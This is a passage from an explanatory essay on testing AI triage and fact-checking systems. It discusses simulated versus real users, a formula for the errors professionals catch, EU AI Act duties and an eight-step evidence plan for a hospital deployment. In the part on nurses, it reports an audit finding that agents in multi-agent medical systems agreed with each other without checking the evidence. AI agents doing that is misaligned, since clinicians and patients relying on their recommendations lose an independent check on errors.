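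Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. A newer model might ask better questions or give clearer advice, so the trial's percentages shouldn't be applied to today's products. The participants also weren't ill. Someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more fully, or might panic and describe them less well.

The trial's more durable lesson is that good results with simulated patients are a reason to begin testing with people but can't replace it. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated users chose the right action in 57.3% of cases. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were either always right or always wrong, whereas real people varied much more. The simulated results only weakly predicted real users' choices of action and did not predict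 their success in naming conditions. The simulated patient used to test Heerschap and colleagues' prompted tool may have been similarly unrealistic, because it expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of its answers.

### Nurses, editors and readers

Developers often argue that a professional will catch a system's mistakes. The formula can include this by using the professional's final decision instead of the system's label. If *Q*(*k* | *i*, *j*) is the probability that a professional who sees the label *j* for a case of type *i* decides on *k*, then

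*P*(final decision *k* | *i*) = Σ *P*(*j* | *i*) × *Q*(*k* | *i*, *j*), summed over all labels *j*

Suppose nurses know that system B is unreliable and catch 18 of the 20 emergencies it misses, but they trust system A and catch only one of the five it misses. The hospital would then miss two emergencies with B and four with A. System A could therefore be more dangerous in use even though it misses fewer emergencies on its own, and only a study of nurses working with each system could show whether this happens.

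A person and an AI may work poorly together even when the person is an expert. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and another in which a language model only slightly improved physicians' diagnoses. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the professionals did with its help.

The information shown to the professional is likely to affect *Q*. Zhu and colleagues, whose audit found agents agreeing without checking the evidence, recommend that multi-agent medical systems show clinicians their uncertainties and dissenting views. They also advise clinicians to treat even a unanimous recommendation as a hypothesis to check. A nurse who sees only "ESI 3" has little reason to question it, but would know what to look for if the system also showed that one agent had flagged a possible heart attack. A trial could measure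 whether showing this information leads to more errors being caught or just slows everyone down.

Readers of an automated fact-check usually make the final decision about the claim, so the good or harm a verdict does depends on whether they accept it. An experiment could randomly assign readers to see a claim alone, with an automated verdict, or with a professional fact-checker's verdict, and then measure what they believe and whether they would share the claim. The researchers should report the results separately for correct and incorrect verdicts. Otherwise, many correct verdicts with small benefits could hide a few wrong ones that seriously mislead people.

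Such an experiment would also test the drift towards half-true. A half-true verdict on a false claim might bring readers who had believed the claim closer to the truth, but make it more believable to readers who had doubted it. The harm from labelling false claims half-true therefore depends on what readers believed beforehand.

### Legal duties

The law also treats the two domains differently. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes systems for triaging patients in emergency healthcare as high-risk. Mekky and colleagues list conformity assessments, transparency and human oversight among the duties for high-risk systems. Fact-checking isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The nearest counterpart is a duty to disclose that AI generated a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, with an exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which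 someone takes editorial responsibility. Developers need to check the version in force for changes and for when each duty takes effect.

Legal categories don't settle how much harm an error does. Mekky and colleagues note that the Act treats decisions about access to education as high-risk, yet they put education in their moderate group because students have other teachers and chances to recover. Both choices are defensible, since a wrong decision about a university place does more lasting harm than recommending an exercise that is too easy.

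Meeting a legal duty isn't proof of safety either. A hospital could provide human oversight by having a nurse approve every triage level, but this would protect patients only if the nurse had the time and information to notice errors. A product's legal classification also depends partly on its intended purpose, but people may use a general chatbot for triage even if its developer didn't intend it. *CARE-Bench* cites a survey in which 41% of people who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

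### The evidence for one deployment

Suppose a hospital wants to claim that a triage assistant is safe to use at its front desk. It needs the following evidence, roughly in this order, so that a bad result can stop the project before it puts patients at risk.

1. **A description of the use.** The hospital specifies the version of the system, the patients it will assess, the information it will receive, who will act on its answers, and what staff would do without it. Evidence about a different version or use counts only as far as these details match.
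2. **The mix of patients.** Staff count how often each level of urgency and each dangerous condition occurs at that desk.
3. **Costs and limits.** Clinicians, managers and patients agree on the relative costs of errors before they see any results. They may also set a maximum rate of missed emergencies that no saving elsewhere can offset.
4. **A test of the whole pipeline.** Researchers run it on enough independent local cases, including unusual emergencies and incomplete notes. Clinicians set the reference labels without seeing the system's answers, and the report gives the full confusion matrix, including questions and referrals, for each important group of patients.
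5. **A test with its users.** Nurses or patients use the system on realistic cases, and researchers compare their decisions with those of a randomly chosen group that works without it.
6. **A silent trial.** The system assesses real patients as they arrive, but staff don't see its answers. Researchers compare those answers with what happened to the patients, which reveals problems such as missing vital signs or delayed records.
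7. **A controlled trial in practice.** Staff begin to use the answers under close supervision, while similar shifts or departments continue as before. The trial measures delays, missed emergencies, crowding and outcomes for all patients, including those whom the system didn't assess. The hospital decides in advance which results would make it stop.
8. **Monitoring.** After the trial, staff keep checking a sample of cases, including patients whom the system rated as low-risk, because the hospital may never hear about an error if the patient goes elsewhere. A new model, a revised prompt or a change in the patients sends the hospital back to the earliest step that the change affects.
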